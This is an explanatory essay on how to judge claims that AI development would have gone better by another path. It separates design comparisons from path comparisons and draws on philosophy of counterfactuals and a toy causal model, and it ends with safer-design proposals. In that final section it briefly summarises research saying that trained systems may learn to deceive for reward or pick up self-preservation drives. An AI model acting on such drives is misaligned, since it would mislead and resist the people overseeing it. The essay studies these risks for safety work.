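# Would Another Path for AI Have Been Better? How to Judge Counterfactual Claims About Development Strategy

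## What is being claimed when someone says another path would have been better

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened, or would happen, if something were different. Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often include them, as when people say AI would have gone better if some company had built another kind of system, released it later, stopped, or never existed. Suppose a company could have built a system that took longer to develop but that outsiders could check, and it released a faster, more opaque one instead. A critic who says the checkable system would have been better might mean that it was the better design, the one to choose if both were available in the same world. Or the critic might mean that the world would be better off today if the company had built it. It is easy to shift from one meaning to the other within a sentence.

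The companies in such arguments are usually frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that two American state laws aimed at these labs, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

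Demis Hassabis, cofounder and chair of Google DeepMind, has made such a claim about AI. He told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have left AI in the lab for longer, and he described the alternative when Cleo Abram raised the remark in Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO* (2026). In his account, scientists would have approached the last stages of general AI slowly, in a joint effort like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that many European states run together. This might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would have brought cures and new materials. Hassabis says a "ferocious commercial pressure race" happened instead. But he also credits the race with speeding up progress, giving the public systems only three to six months behind those in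 the labs, and revealing flaws that appear only when millions of people use a system.

### Design claims and path claims

Someone making a design claim holds that one system or strategy is better than another under the same conditions. Someone making a path claim holds that the world would have gone better if a given actor had chosen the alternative, allowing for how everyone else would have reacted.

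Let a be what the lab actually chose and b the alternative. R(x) is how others respond to choice x, including how they respond to one another, up to whatever date the comparison stops at. V(x, r) is the value of the outcome when the lab chooses x and others do r. Value here means whatever the speaker counts as good, so long as the speaker counts the same things on both sides; where the outcome is uncertain, V is an average weighted by probability. The design comparison is

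V(b, R(a)) − V(a, R(a)).

R(a) appears in both halves. Rivals launch the same products on the same dates, customers sign up in the same numbers, legislators pass the same laws, and only the lab's own system differs. The path comparison is

V(b, R(b)) − V(a, R(a)).

Take the design comparison away from the path comparison and what remains is the response term:

V(b, R(b)) − V(b, R(a)).

So the path comparison is always the design comparison plus the response term. This is arithmetic and requires no theory of counterfactuals. If others would have acted the same way whichever system the lab built, the response term is zero, and the two claims are either both true or both false.

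Some invented numbers show how much they can differ. If the actual outcome is worth 50 and the checkable system in the same surroundings would have been worth 60, the design comparison is +10 in every row below.

| What others do if the lab builds the checkable system | V(b, R(b)) | Design comparison | Response term | Path comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what they really did | 60 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
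| Some customers move to a faster rival | 54 | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| A rival fills the gap with an equally opaque system | 50 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Rivals see an opening and cut their own testing | 42 | +10 | −18 | −8 |
| Regulators begin to demand the same checks of everybody | 70 | +10 | +10 | +20 |

The middle row is a case of replacement, in which another actor does all or part of what the first declined to do, sooner or later. People who say that frontier AI was coming anyway are making a strong claim about R(b). Amodei calls the technology's creation probably inevitable and expects that if one company does not build it, others will do so almost as quickly. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), by contrast, does not assume that the present situation had to come about. It lists roads not taken, such as publicly owned computing power and smaller, specialised systems, and labels as a hypothesis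 the idea that commercial priorities drew attention away from such systems. Both positions could be true, because powerful AI might have been bound to arrive in some form while its form stayed open.

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic. Suppose a drug makes patients feel well enough to take up exercise, and their health improves. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) isolates the drug's own contribution by considering how patients would have fared on the drug with only as much exercise as they would have taken without it. The gain that remains is the "natural direct effect", and the rest, which comes from the extra exercise, is the "natural indirect effect". The design comparison corresponds to the direct effect and the response term to the indirect one. V(b, R(a)) is similarly hypothetical. It describes a world in which everybody reacts to the checkable system as though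 it were the opaque one, and no choice by the lab would have produced that world unless R(a) and R(b) happened to coincide.

There is a second way to split the total. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the indirect effect with the original choice held in place, which here gives V(a, R(b)) − V(a, R(a)). The designs are then compared in the surroundings that the alternative would have created, which gives V(b, R(b)) − V(a, R(b)). In the last row of the table, regulators demand checks of everybody. If they would also have kept the opaque system out of hospitals and banks, so that V(a, R(b)) is only 40, the checkable design is ahead by 30 in those surroundings, not 10, and the responses contribute −10 instead of +10. The total is +20 either way, but someone who says "the design alone was worth 10" has to say in which surroundings. Below, "the design comparison" always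 means the one made in R(a), the surroundings that really existed.

A benchmark test measures a different quantity, V(b, r) − V(a, r). The tester picks the surroundings r, which need not resemble R(a), and runs both systems in them.

### Who responds

The responders fall into three groups: competitors, users and regulators.

Competitors can shrink or cancel a design's advantage by selling what the careful lab held back, and they can enlarge it by copying the careful lab's methods. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) defines an AI development race as a game in which every player repeatedly chooses between slower Safe development and faster Unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with such a race, in which participants adjusted their choices to their opponent's earlier ones, and those who were behind were more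 likely to choose Unsafe. If players match each other's choices, a Safe choice may prompt a Safe one in return. But the slower lab falls behind, which puts it under pressure to go Unsafe, so it may not stick to b for long. The game leaves out most of what makes up a real company, so the result is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

Users can cancel a checkable system's advantage by not using it, since a safe product protects few people if most of them use something else. They can also increase that advantage by preferring products that someone has checked. Labs learn from users too. According to Hassabis, no in-house testing can replace millions of people trying a system, so a lab that waits longer to release its system learns less about it, at least from users.

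Regulators can enlarge the advantage by requiring every lab to do what one has shown to be feasible, or shrink it by treating one lab's good conduct as a sign that no rule is needed. Governments are also buyers, and Fletcher and Khan suggest that their purchasing standards could become the most consequential lever, because companies build what public bodies buy.

### Whose choice is supposed to be different

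The "if" part of a counterfactual is its antecedent, and small additions to it can change whether the counterfactual is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a standard example. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would not have won. If I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg and my opponents were snails, I would have won. The antecedents of claims about AI strategy vary in the same way, but less visibly, and people often conflate three of them.

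With the one-lab antecedent, a single company chooses differently and its rivals can react. With the all-labs antecedent, every lab makes the alternative choice, so the rivals' decisions are part of b instead of R. Users, regulators and any developers not covered by "all" can still react. Amodei considers a version in which all companies in democratic countries stop or slow down, and objects that authoritarian countries would carry on. His objection depends on those countries remaining in R, so it would not apply to a claim about every developer on Earth, though one could then ask how such an agreement would have come about.

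The wiser-society antecedent holds almost nothing fixed, because it supposes that governments, investors and the public are all more careful than they are. Anthropic uses this antecedent and the one-lab antecedent in consecutive sentences of *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic writes that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It then describes its own strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. A person can consistently think that the world is developing AI badly and that one company's withdrawal would not have fixed this. Evidence for the first claim does not help settle the second.

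Hassabis's wish that "AI should have stayed in the lab for longer" needs the same sorting, because it doesn't mention that other labs would have had to hold back too. By his account, several labs were already experimenting with language systems when OpenAI scaled one up and released it as ChatGPT. Restraint at DeepMind alone would have left OpenAI free to do that. A joint effort like CERN would have needed the other labs to take part, and probably governments as well. The slow, careful science that makes his wish attractive therefore assumes one of the broader antecedents.

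Changing society would not necessarily have made it wiser, either. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to Hassabis or to OpenAI's Sam Altman. The post responds to people who blame Yudkowsky and others worried about AI for helping to start the race. It argues that Yudkowsky and the others sped up AI development but also gave the leading firms an early interest in safety, and that a fair counterfactual has to remove both effects.

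### Past choices and open ones

A claim about another path can concern a past choice ("If the lab had built the checkable system") or one that is still open ("If the lab were to build it"). Philosophers count both as counterfactuals, although the second is not yet contrary to fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theory, a prominent theory of rational choice, rests on statements of the second kind. Under this theory, an agent should pick the action that would most likely bring about good outcomes if the agent were to take it.

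Whether the choice is past or still open determines what a person has to estimate. If it is past, a and R(a) have happened and left records, though labs may keep some of them private, and only the b side is imaginary. If the choice is still open, R(a) is a forecast too. But an open choice can still go either way, while a verdict on the past can only assign credit or blame, or teach a lesson.

Another path could have been better even if nobody at the time had good reason to take it. Hassabis says that language turned out to be much easier for machines than even the optimists in the field had expected, and he thinks that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how fast ChatGPT would spread. The claim that another path would have been better is about outcomes, and criticizing the people who made the decisions requires a further argument.

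Environmental accountants have had to sort out the same questions in life cycle assessment, which adds up the burdens a product causes from raw material to waste. A table in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* (2003) separates past from future on one axis and, on the other, "Who shall we blame?" from "What would have happened if we had or had not done this?" Path claims belong with the second question. In *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policymakers*, Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) argue that confusing the two kinds of assessment has practical consequences, because analysts often present attributional results, which assign existing burdens to products, as if a policy based on them would deliver the calculated benefits.

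### Three views of what would support the claim

One view is that comparing designs is enough to judge the lab's strategy. On this view, someone who shows that b beats a in the same surroundings doesn't also need to guess about rivals.

Another view is that a person who says the world would have gone better must also account for responses. They should explain at least whether the responses would have helped or hurt, and whether the effect would have been large enough to outweigh the design's advantage.

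Sceptics argue that neither comparing designs nor estimating how people would have responded can tell us whether another path would have been better. Comparing designs answers a narrower question, and the response depends on the reactions of too many people for anyone to estimate it well enough.

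## How philosophers decide what would have happened

Anyone who says what would have happened imagines one thing changed and keeps many others as they were. The difficulty is choosing which others to keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out this problem in 1947, and a standard illustration is an unstruck match. "If someone had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true. But a struck match lights only if it is dry and there is enough oxygen and not too much wind, so anyone who accepts the sentence must be keeping those facts. They can't be keeping all the facts, because one of them is that the match did not light.

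Keeping every fact that is logically consistent with the antecedent doesn't work either. A match can be struck and stay unlit without contradiction, so we would have to keep the fact that it didn't light. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with the antecedent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he saw that it would be circular to define these as the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, because that explains one counterfactual with another.

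Claims about AI labs raise the same problem. Suppose the lab built the opaque system instead of the checkable one, and a rival launched its own product in March. The lab could logically have built the checkable system with the rival still launching in March, but that possibility doesn't justify assuming the launch would still have happened, just as it doesn't justify assuming the match would have stayed unlit. A critic who leaves the launch out of the alternative history also needs a reason.

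### Closest worlds

In *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), Stalnaker extended a suggestion by Frank Ramsey about how to decide whether to believe a sentence of the form "if A, then B". A person should add A to their beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and see whether B is then true. To explain what makes the sentence true, Stalnaker used possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. If A could be made true in several ways, the right one does "the least violence to the correct description and explanation of the actual world". For example, suppose a dry, unlit match had been struck. A world where it stays unlit might preserve one more fact about the actual world, but it would contradict the explanation of why matches light.

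David Lewis published a similar theory in 1973 and restated it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979). On his rule, "If A were so, C would be so" is true if some world where both A and C hold is more similar overall to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. This rule differs from Stalnaker's when worlds tie for closest. Suppose that, among the worlds where the lab delays its release, one where its rival rushes and one where the rival waits too are tied for closest. Stalnaker's rule selects one world, so either "users would have been safer" or "users would not have been safer" is true. On Lewis's rule both are false, so the lab's critic and its defender could both be wrong.

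Either theory can explain why adding to an antecedent may reverse the verdict, as it did for the Olympic athlete with the broken leg. Philosophers call a series like that a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel. Here is one about a lab:

- If the lab had delayed its release by a year, users would have been safer.
- If the lab had delayed its release by a year and its rival had rushed out an untested system, users would not have been safer.
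- If the lab had delayed, its rival had rushed, and regulators had kept the rival's system off the market, users would have been safer.

All three sentences can be true at once, because each is about different possible worlds. In the closest worlds where the lab delays, perhaps the rival carries on at its usual pace. Worlds where the rival rushes are further away, and worlds where regulators also step in are further still. But this doesn't show that the first sentence is true. If the rival was already looking for a chance to get ahead, it rushes in the closest worlds where the lab delays, and the first sentence is false. A critic who asserts that sentence is therefore making an implicit claim about how the rival would respond.

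People often argue about competitors by chaining counterfactuals together ("they would have lost their staff, and then the staff would have..."), but the conclusion of such a chain may not follow from its steps. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor.

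The same kind of reasoning fails in an invented case about a lab. If the lab had closed, its safety researchers would have joined the rival. If its safety researchers had joined the rival, the lab would have raised salaries to win them back. It doesn't follow that if the lab had closed, it would have raised salaries, because in the closest worlds where the researchers leave, the lab is still open. To reason correctly from one step to the next, a person has to keep the earlier assumption and ask what would have happened if the lab had closed *and* the researchers had joined the rival.

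### Nixon's button

All of this depends on what makes one world closer than another. In 1973 Lewis relied on the ordinary idea of overall similarity, and in 1975 Kit Fine showed that this gives the wrong answer in some easy cases. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war, and he never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But in one possible world, he presses it and a wiring fault stops the signal. That world resembles ours much more than a world in ruins does. If the closest world is the one that resembles ours most, the sentence is false.

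Lewis replied that the similarity behind counterfactuals differs from the kind we use in offhand comparisons. He proposed starting from counterfactuals that are clearly true and looking for a standard of similarity that makes them true. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the laws of nature are deterministic, that the button works perfectly and that nobody can stop the launch. He then compared several kinds of world where Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" in the table is an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

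| Kind of world | What happens | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| One small miracle | History is exactly as it was until shortly before. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows. | Closest |
| No miracle | The actual laws hold throughout, so the past must differ too, however far back one looks. | Loses the perfect match with the past |
| A second small miracle afterwards | The signal vanishes in the wire. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and a tape of the click remain. | Spends an extra miracle on an approximate match |
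| A huge miracle afterwards | The signal vanishes and so does every trace that Nixon pressed the button. The future is exactly as it was. | Needs many different violations of law in many places |

Jonathan Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, notes that banning miracles from the closest worlds would solve the Nixon problem. But then the past would differ all the way back, and nobody knows enough to say how. To put the world with one small miracle first, Lewis ranked the considerations in this order:

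1. Above all, avoid big violations of law that are spread over many places and of many kinds.
2. Next, make the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly as large as possible.
3. After that, avoid even small and local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters that people care about greatly.

In ordinary cases, philosophers keep history the same until shortly before the time of the antecedent (the "if" part of the claim), suppose a small departure that makes the antecedent true, and work out what would follow under the laws of nature.

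A problem similar to Fine's objection arises in arguments about AI. People sometimes say that if one lab had not released a powerful system, another would have, and things would have turned out much the same. That claim has to rest on what the rival was able and inclined to do. If closeness meant overall resemblance, the claim would be almost automatically true, because a world where a rival steps in resembles ours more than a world where nobody does. But under Lewis's fourth consideration, how much the result would resemble the actual world counts for little or nothing.

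### What a rival keeps and what it may change

Stalnaker has an example that applies almost directly to AI labs. Someone wonders what would have happened if they had asked their boss for a raise yesterday. Stalnaker says they are thinking about a world with the same history up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same dispositions and habits. The description leaves out the boss's answer, which is what the person wants to find out.

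The same reasoning applies if we replace the boss with a rival lab. The standard theory holds fixed the rival's budget, contracts, half-finished models and appetite for risk, because these are part of history up to the moment of choice. It does not automatically hold fixed what the rival did afterwards, since the rival might have acted differently on seeing a different choice. In the notation used earlier, the function R is the same in both worlds, but its value may change from R(a) to R(b). So on the standard theory, the sentence "the world would have gone better if the lab had built the checkable system" is about V(b, R(b)), which includes responses even if the speaker hasn't thought about them.

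The design comparison uses V(b, R(a)) instead. If the rival would have reacted to the lab's choice, that world requires a second departure from the actual one, which stops news of the choice from affecting the rival's decision. It resembles the world where the signal vanishes on its way from the button to the missiles. Lewis's criteria place such a world further from ours than the one where the rival reacts. A speaker can still talk about it by lengthening the antecedent to "if the lab had built the checkable system and everybody else had done just what they did", but the resulting conditional, which may well be true, makes a different claim from the original.

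Some events after the point of change stay the same in the imagined history. In a kind of case that Sidney Morgenbesser pointed out, a man declines to bet on a coin toss, the coin comes up heads, and a friend tells him that he would have won if he had bet on heads. The friend seems right, even though he assumes the same result for a toss that landed after the man declined. Lewis admitted that he did not know why approximate resemblance seems to count in this case and not in others. A natural explanation is that the bet would not have influenced the coin. By the same reasoning, if an earthquake shut a chip factory six months after the lab's decision, a critic may assume that the earthquake would still have happened. The critic may also assume this of a rival's launch if nothing the lab did could have affected it, but that requires evidence about the rival.

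### A small model with a lab, a rival and an outcome

A structural causal model makes the choice of facts explicit. It is a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on others, and it can be used to compute what follows from changing a variable. The left side of each equation depends on the right side, but not the reverse. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these models, evaluates a counterfactual in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

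In this invented example, L is the number of months the lab tests its system before release, R is the number of months its rival tests, and H is the number of serious incidents in the following year. The rival learns the lab's plan before choosing its own.

- L := u_L
- R := u_R − 0.5 × L
- H := u_H − L − 3 × R

The u terms stand for everything outside the model, such as the lab's priorities, the rival's basic caution and how many criminals were active that year. In the second equation, the rival drops half a month of its own testing for every month the lab adds, because it sees an opportunity when the lab is slow. In the third, a month of testing by the lab prevents one incident and a month by the rival prevents three, because the rival has more users.

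The lab actually tested for 2 months, the rival tested for 5, and there were 20 incidents. What would have happened if the lab had tested for 8 months?

**Abduction** uses the observed facts to work out the background terms. Since L was 2, u_L is 2. The rival's equation gives 5 = u_R − 1, so u_R is 6. The last equation gives 20 = u_H − 2 − 15, so u_H is 37. These values describe this rival in this year. Someone who instead used an industry average for u_R, say 8, would be working out what a typical rival would have done.

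**Action** makes the antecedent true by replacing the lab's equation with L := 8, which plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. The other equations, u_R and u_H stay the same. In the model, the lab's choice no longer depends on its usual causes, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this step as "surgically" removing the arrows that lead into the variable.

**Prediction** computes the remaining values. The rival now tests for 6 − 4 = 2 months, and there are 37 − 8 − 6 = 23 incidents.

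The lab's extra care would have led to three more incidents than there really were. The other calculation keeps the rival doing what it actually did, so the action step also replaces the rival's equation with R := 5. The number of incidents is then 37 − 8 − 15 = 14, or six fewer than there really were.

| | Lab's testing (L) | Rival's testing (R) | Incidents (H) | Difference from actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
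| What happened | 2 months | 5 months | 20 | |
| Lab tests longer, rival free to react | 8 months | 2 months | 23 | +3 |
| Lab tests longer, rival's testing held fixed | 8 months | 5 months | 14 | −6 |

If value is the number of incidents avoided, the design comparison is +6, the response term is −9 and the path comparison is −3. Both comparisons are correct. The design comparison holds the rival's testing fixed to measure the effect of the lab's own extra months, while the path comparison lets the rival respond and measures the effect of the lab's decision to add those months. The figure of 14 assumes that the rival's testing stays fixed, so it doesn't show that the decision would have made the world safer.

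In the model, the coin also lands the same way when the bet changes, as we would naturally expect, because no equation makes the coin depend on the bet. In the lab's case, u_H stays at 37 in every row, so the imagined year has the same criminals and the same bad luck as the real one.

### What would have had to be different beforehand

When told that a company might have acted out of character, people often object that it would have had to be a different company. This can be a fair point, but it changes the counterfactual. Lewis discusses an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help.

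Philosophers call reasoning from a changed present to a changed past "backtracking". The argument that Jack would help is an example. Lewis thinks that backtracking can be correct in a context that invites it, and that phrases like "would have to have been" are a sign of it. But people soon return to the usual reading, in which the quarrel took place and Jim somehow overcame his pride.

Suppose a lab's investors want quick returns and its leaders want to be first, and a critic says it should have spent two more years on testing. On the usual reading, the investors and leaders stay as they were until shortly before the decision, and then the board somehow votes for the delay. The impatient investors might respond by withholding money or forcing out the chief executive, and the delay might last three months instead of two years. Investors therefore belong in R, along with competitors, users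 and regulators.

On the backtracking reading, a lab that chose to wait must have had patient investors, so the delay would have lasted. But whatever made this lab's investors patient might have made other labs' investors patient too, and the whole industry might have been slower. The delay looks better on this reading partly because the critic has changed more than the lab's choice without saying so. A lab that thinks its rivals reason as it does may be tempted to make a similar inference, that if it holds back, they will too. Someone who wants to argue for patient investors can do so openly by including them in the antecedent.

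Supposing a different event sometimes means changing what happened before it. Lewis allows a short transition before the antecedent because a match lying a foot from the striking surface can't get there instantly. A board's vote to postpone a release needs little preparation, but a system that outsiders can check might need a different research programme that began three years earlier. If so, history has to change at that point, and competitors have three years to hear about the programme, hire people away from it or copy it. In general, the more ambitious the alternative, the earlier history has to change and the more time others have to respond. Lewis also warns that the transition could go in several ways, with no fact about which of them would have happened.

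### "If they had built safer AI"

"If they had built safer AI" covers many alternatives. The lab might have tested the same system for longer, sold a weaker one, restricted who could use it, or built the checkable system. On a closest-world theory, the sentence is about whichever of these departs least from what the lab did, which might be a few more weeks of testing. A critic could then be right that the world would have been better if the lab had built safer AI, but that would not support the case for the checkable system.

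Listeners may take the critic to be making the stronger claim that any of the alternatives would have been better. The grammar encourages this reading. If someone says that the light would be on if the left or the right switch were up, it seems reasonable to conclude that it would be on if the left switch were up. But this kind of inference has apparent counterexamples, including one from McKay and van Inwagen reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They imagine that Spain wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War but preferred the Axis to the Allies. In that case, it is true that Spain would have chosen the Axis if it had joined the Allies or the Axis, but plainly false that it would have chosen the Axis if it had joined the Allies.

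Philosophers disagree about whether to reject the inference or explain the Spanish case away. It is sensible not to rely on the inference for claims about AI. A rival would respond quite differently to a short delay than to a new kind of system, since it might not even notice the delay. A critic who means to claim that either change would have been better therefore needs to defend the claim for each one.

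An antecedent can be vague even when it names a single alternative. In an example from W. V. Quine, one person says that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and another says he would have used catapults. The first imagines a ruthless Caesar with modern weapons, while the second imagines him with the weapons of his own time. Similarly, supposing that university scientists had run a leading AI lab in 2022 leaves open whether they would have had the company's computers or a university's. Someone who praises their caution may be imagining them with the company's money and a university's lack of customers, and if so should say it.

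### Objections to similarity, and the role of context

Many philosophers doubt that similarity between worlds is the right foundation. Some say that Lewis's criteria do not produce the results he intended. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to show that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. His argument relies on thermodynamically irreversible processes, such as ice melting in warm water. If he is right, the criteria do not reliably justify holding the past fixed, although doing so may still be right.

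Others object to the way Lewis arrived at his criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lee Bowie argued that no one could justify such a system of weights independently of the verdicts it is supposed to explain, and Paul Horwich asked why people would have evolved so "baroque" a notion. This objection matters more for AI strategy than for Nixon. Everyone agrees about the button, so the criteria have something to match. People do not agree about whether a slower lab would have made the world safer, and criteria chosen to fit the easy cases have no special authority in a hard one. Alan Hájek adds that science makes no use of similarity between worlds. (He also argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, whatever the theory.)

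Other approaches replace similarity with different criteria. Angelika Kratzer and Frank Veltman developed a version of Goodman's approach in which the context supplies the further premises. In Kratzer's version, the speaker must keep some premises and tries to keep others, but may have to give those up. Other philosophers use objective chance. They ask how likely the outcome was, given the antecedent, shortly before it was settled that the antecedent was false. This suits path claims quite well, because a rival's reaction is rarely certain and V is already a probability-weighted average.

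Structural causal models also avoid relying on similarity, but most versions can handle only simple antecedents, so "if they had built safer AI" would need rewriting before anyone could put it into the equations. It is also unclear what the equations mean. Pearl and several others treat them as the basic mechanisms or laws of a system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*. If the rival's equation instead just means "if the lab had tested for x months, the rival would have tested for y", then the model explains counterfactuals using other counterfactuals, which is Goodman's circle again. The model would still be useful for working out what one set of counterfactuals implies about another.

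These theories disagree less than one might expect about how to treat rivals. In a causal model, whatever depends on the lab's choice changes with it. A chance account must also include the chance that the rival reacts. Kratzer's theory more easily allows the design reading, because in some contexts everyone else's conduct could be treated as fixed. When two engineers compare systems over lunch, "it would have been better to build the other one" may well mean that the other one was the better design, but the same words probably mean something else in an argument about whether the company should have existed.

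Most current theories give context a role like this, and much of the recent debate is about how context changes during a conversation. Schwarz's *Reversible Sobel Sequences* discusses the claims that if the United States had destroyed its nuclear weapons in 1965, there would have been war, and that if every country had done so, there would have been peace. Both seem true when stated in that order. But after someone has considered that every country might have disarmed, it no longer seems certain that American disarmament would have led to war.

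Some philosophers, including Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, take this as evidence for an older, stricter theory, on which a counterfactual is true only if the consequent holds in *every* relevant world where the antecedent does. Mentioning a new possibility can make more worlds relevant, so a sentence that people accepted a minute ago may no longer be acceptable. Defenders of the closest-world approach have proposed their own explanations, which also rely on shifts in context, and the dispute is not settled.

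Schwarz shows that the order does not always matter. Suppose someone promised to pick up a friend at the station, and did. If they had not turned up, they would have broken their promise. This still seems true after we consider that if they had never promised, staying at home would not have broken a promise. Far-fetched possibilities do not undermine the claim, because not turning up is breaking the promise.

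Some claims about AI systems are similarly secure. If the lab had published its test results, outsiders could have read them, whatever the rival did. "Users would have been safer" is more like the sentence about war, because it depends on what others would have done. A defender of the lab can make people less willing to accept it just by asking, "But what if the rival had rushed?", without giving any evidence that the rival was likely to rush. A critic can likewise make people more willing to accept it by asking them to imagine that every lab had waited.

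### What the theories leave open

The theories narrow down which facts matter for a claim about a lab. These include the rival's dispositions at the time of the lab's choice and anything later that didn't depend on that choice. The rival's actual behaviour afterwards matters mainly as evidence of those dispositions. But we can't learn the dispositions from philosophy, and we may not be able to learn them from the historical record either.

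The model above shows why. Its second equation has the rival testing less when the lab tests more. Suppose instead that the rival tends to test more when the lab does, so the equation is R := u_R + 0.5 × L. This fits the observed facts equally well: with L at 2 and R at 5, u_R is 4 instead of 6. If the lab had tested for 8 months, the rival would also have tested for 8, and there would have been 37 − 8 − 24 = 5 incidents. That is 15 fewer than actually occurred, whereas the original equation gave 3 more. The design comparison, which holds the rival at 5 months, gives 14 incidents with either equation. The two predictions differ because of the sign in front of 0.5, which we can't determine from a single history in which the lab tested for 2 months.

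Evidence about other occasions can help show what would have happened. Stalnaker says that a person who never asked for a raise could watch how the boss responds to a similar request from somebody else, or ask the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in. Both would be relevant, though not decisive, because they are evidence about the actual boss, whose habits the imagined boss shares. To judge how a rival would have reacted if a lab had delayed a release, one might look at whether the rival lengthened or shortened its testing when another company postponed one, or at the rival's plans for such a delay.

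## The case for comparing designs directly

Someone who compares only designs doesn't need to consider the rival's habits. The best-known proposals for safer designs start from a hazard, trace it to a feature of an AI system, and describe a system without that feature.

### Systems without the dangerous feature

Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to work out a "Friendly" goal, one that an AI far more intelligent than people could pursue without disaster. Karnofsky supposed that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for such a goal. He still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, because everything would depend on a complex, untested theory.

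He preferred what he called tool AI. In his terms, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only shows the user its calculation. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. Tool AI is meant to remove the hazard of a powerful system acting on a badly chosen goal by leaving out the instruction to carry out the action.

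Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to a whole economy of AI systems. He pictured general intelligence as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. An excellent translation service might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and developers who optimized it for quality and efficiency would get a system that used its computation only for translating.

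Many theorists expect goal-directed AI to protect itself and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Drexler argues that this tendency comes from open-ended goals that extend into the indefinite future, and that such behavior does not help with a bounded task, however intelligent the system is. He also lists risks from AI services, including bad actors, addictive applications and easier construction of dangerous agents.

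The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want to prevent people from losing control of AI agents, and they trace the danger to two standard training methods. Systems trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and systems trained on rewards may learn to deceive because deception earns rewards. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data, including why people write what they write. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

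LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says that agency rests on a system's ability to affect the world, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence. The Scientist AI design limits the first two and keeps the intelligence. LawZero hopes that scientists will use the system for research and that companies will use it as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

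*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), adds a mathematical result that relies on two features of training. Developers label most text as something a person said, so the system learns "someone claimed X" without having to accept X. They also never reward the system for what happens after people receive its answers, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance.

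Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. Sort all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores. Let R_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and let C_bad be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

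probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The authors expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only for a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also expect C_bad to be small, because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

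### Why the design might be enough

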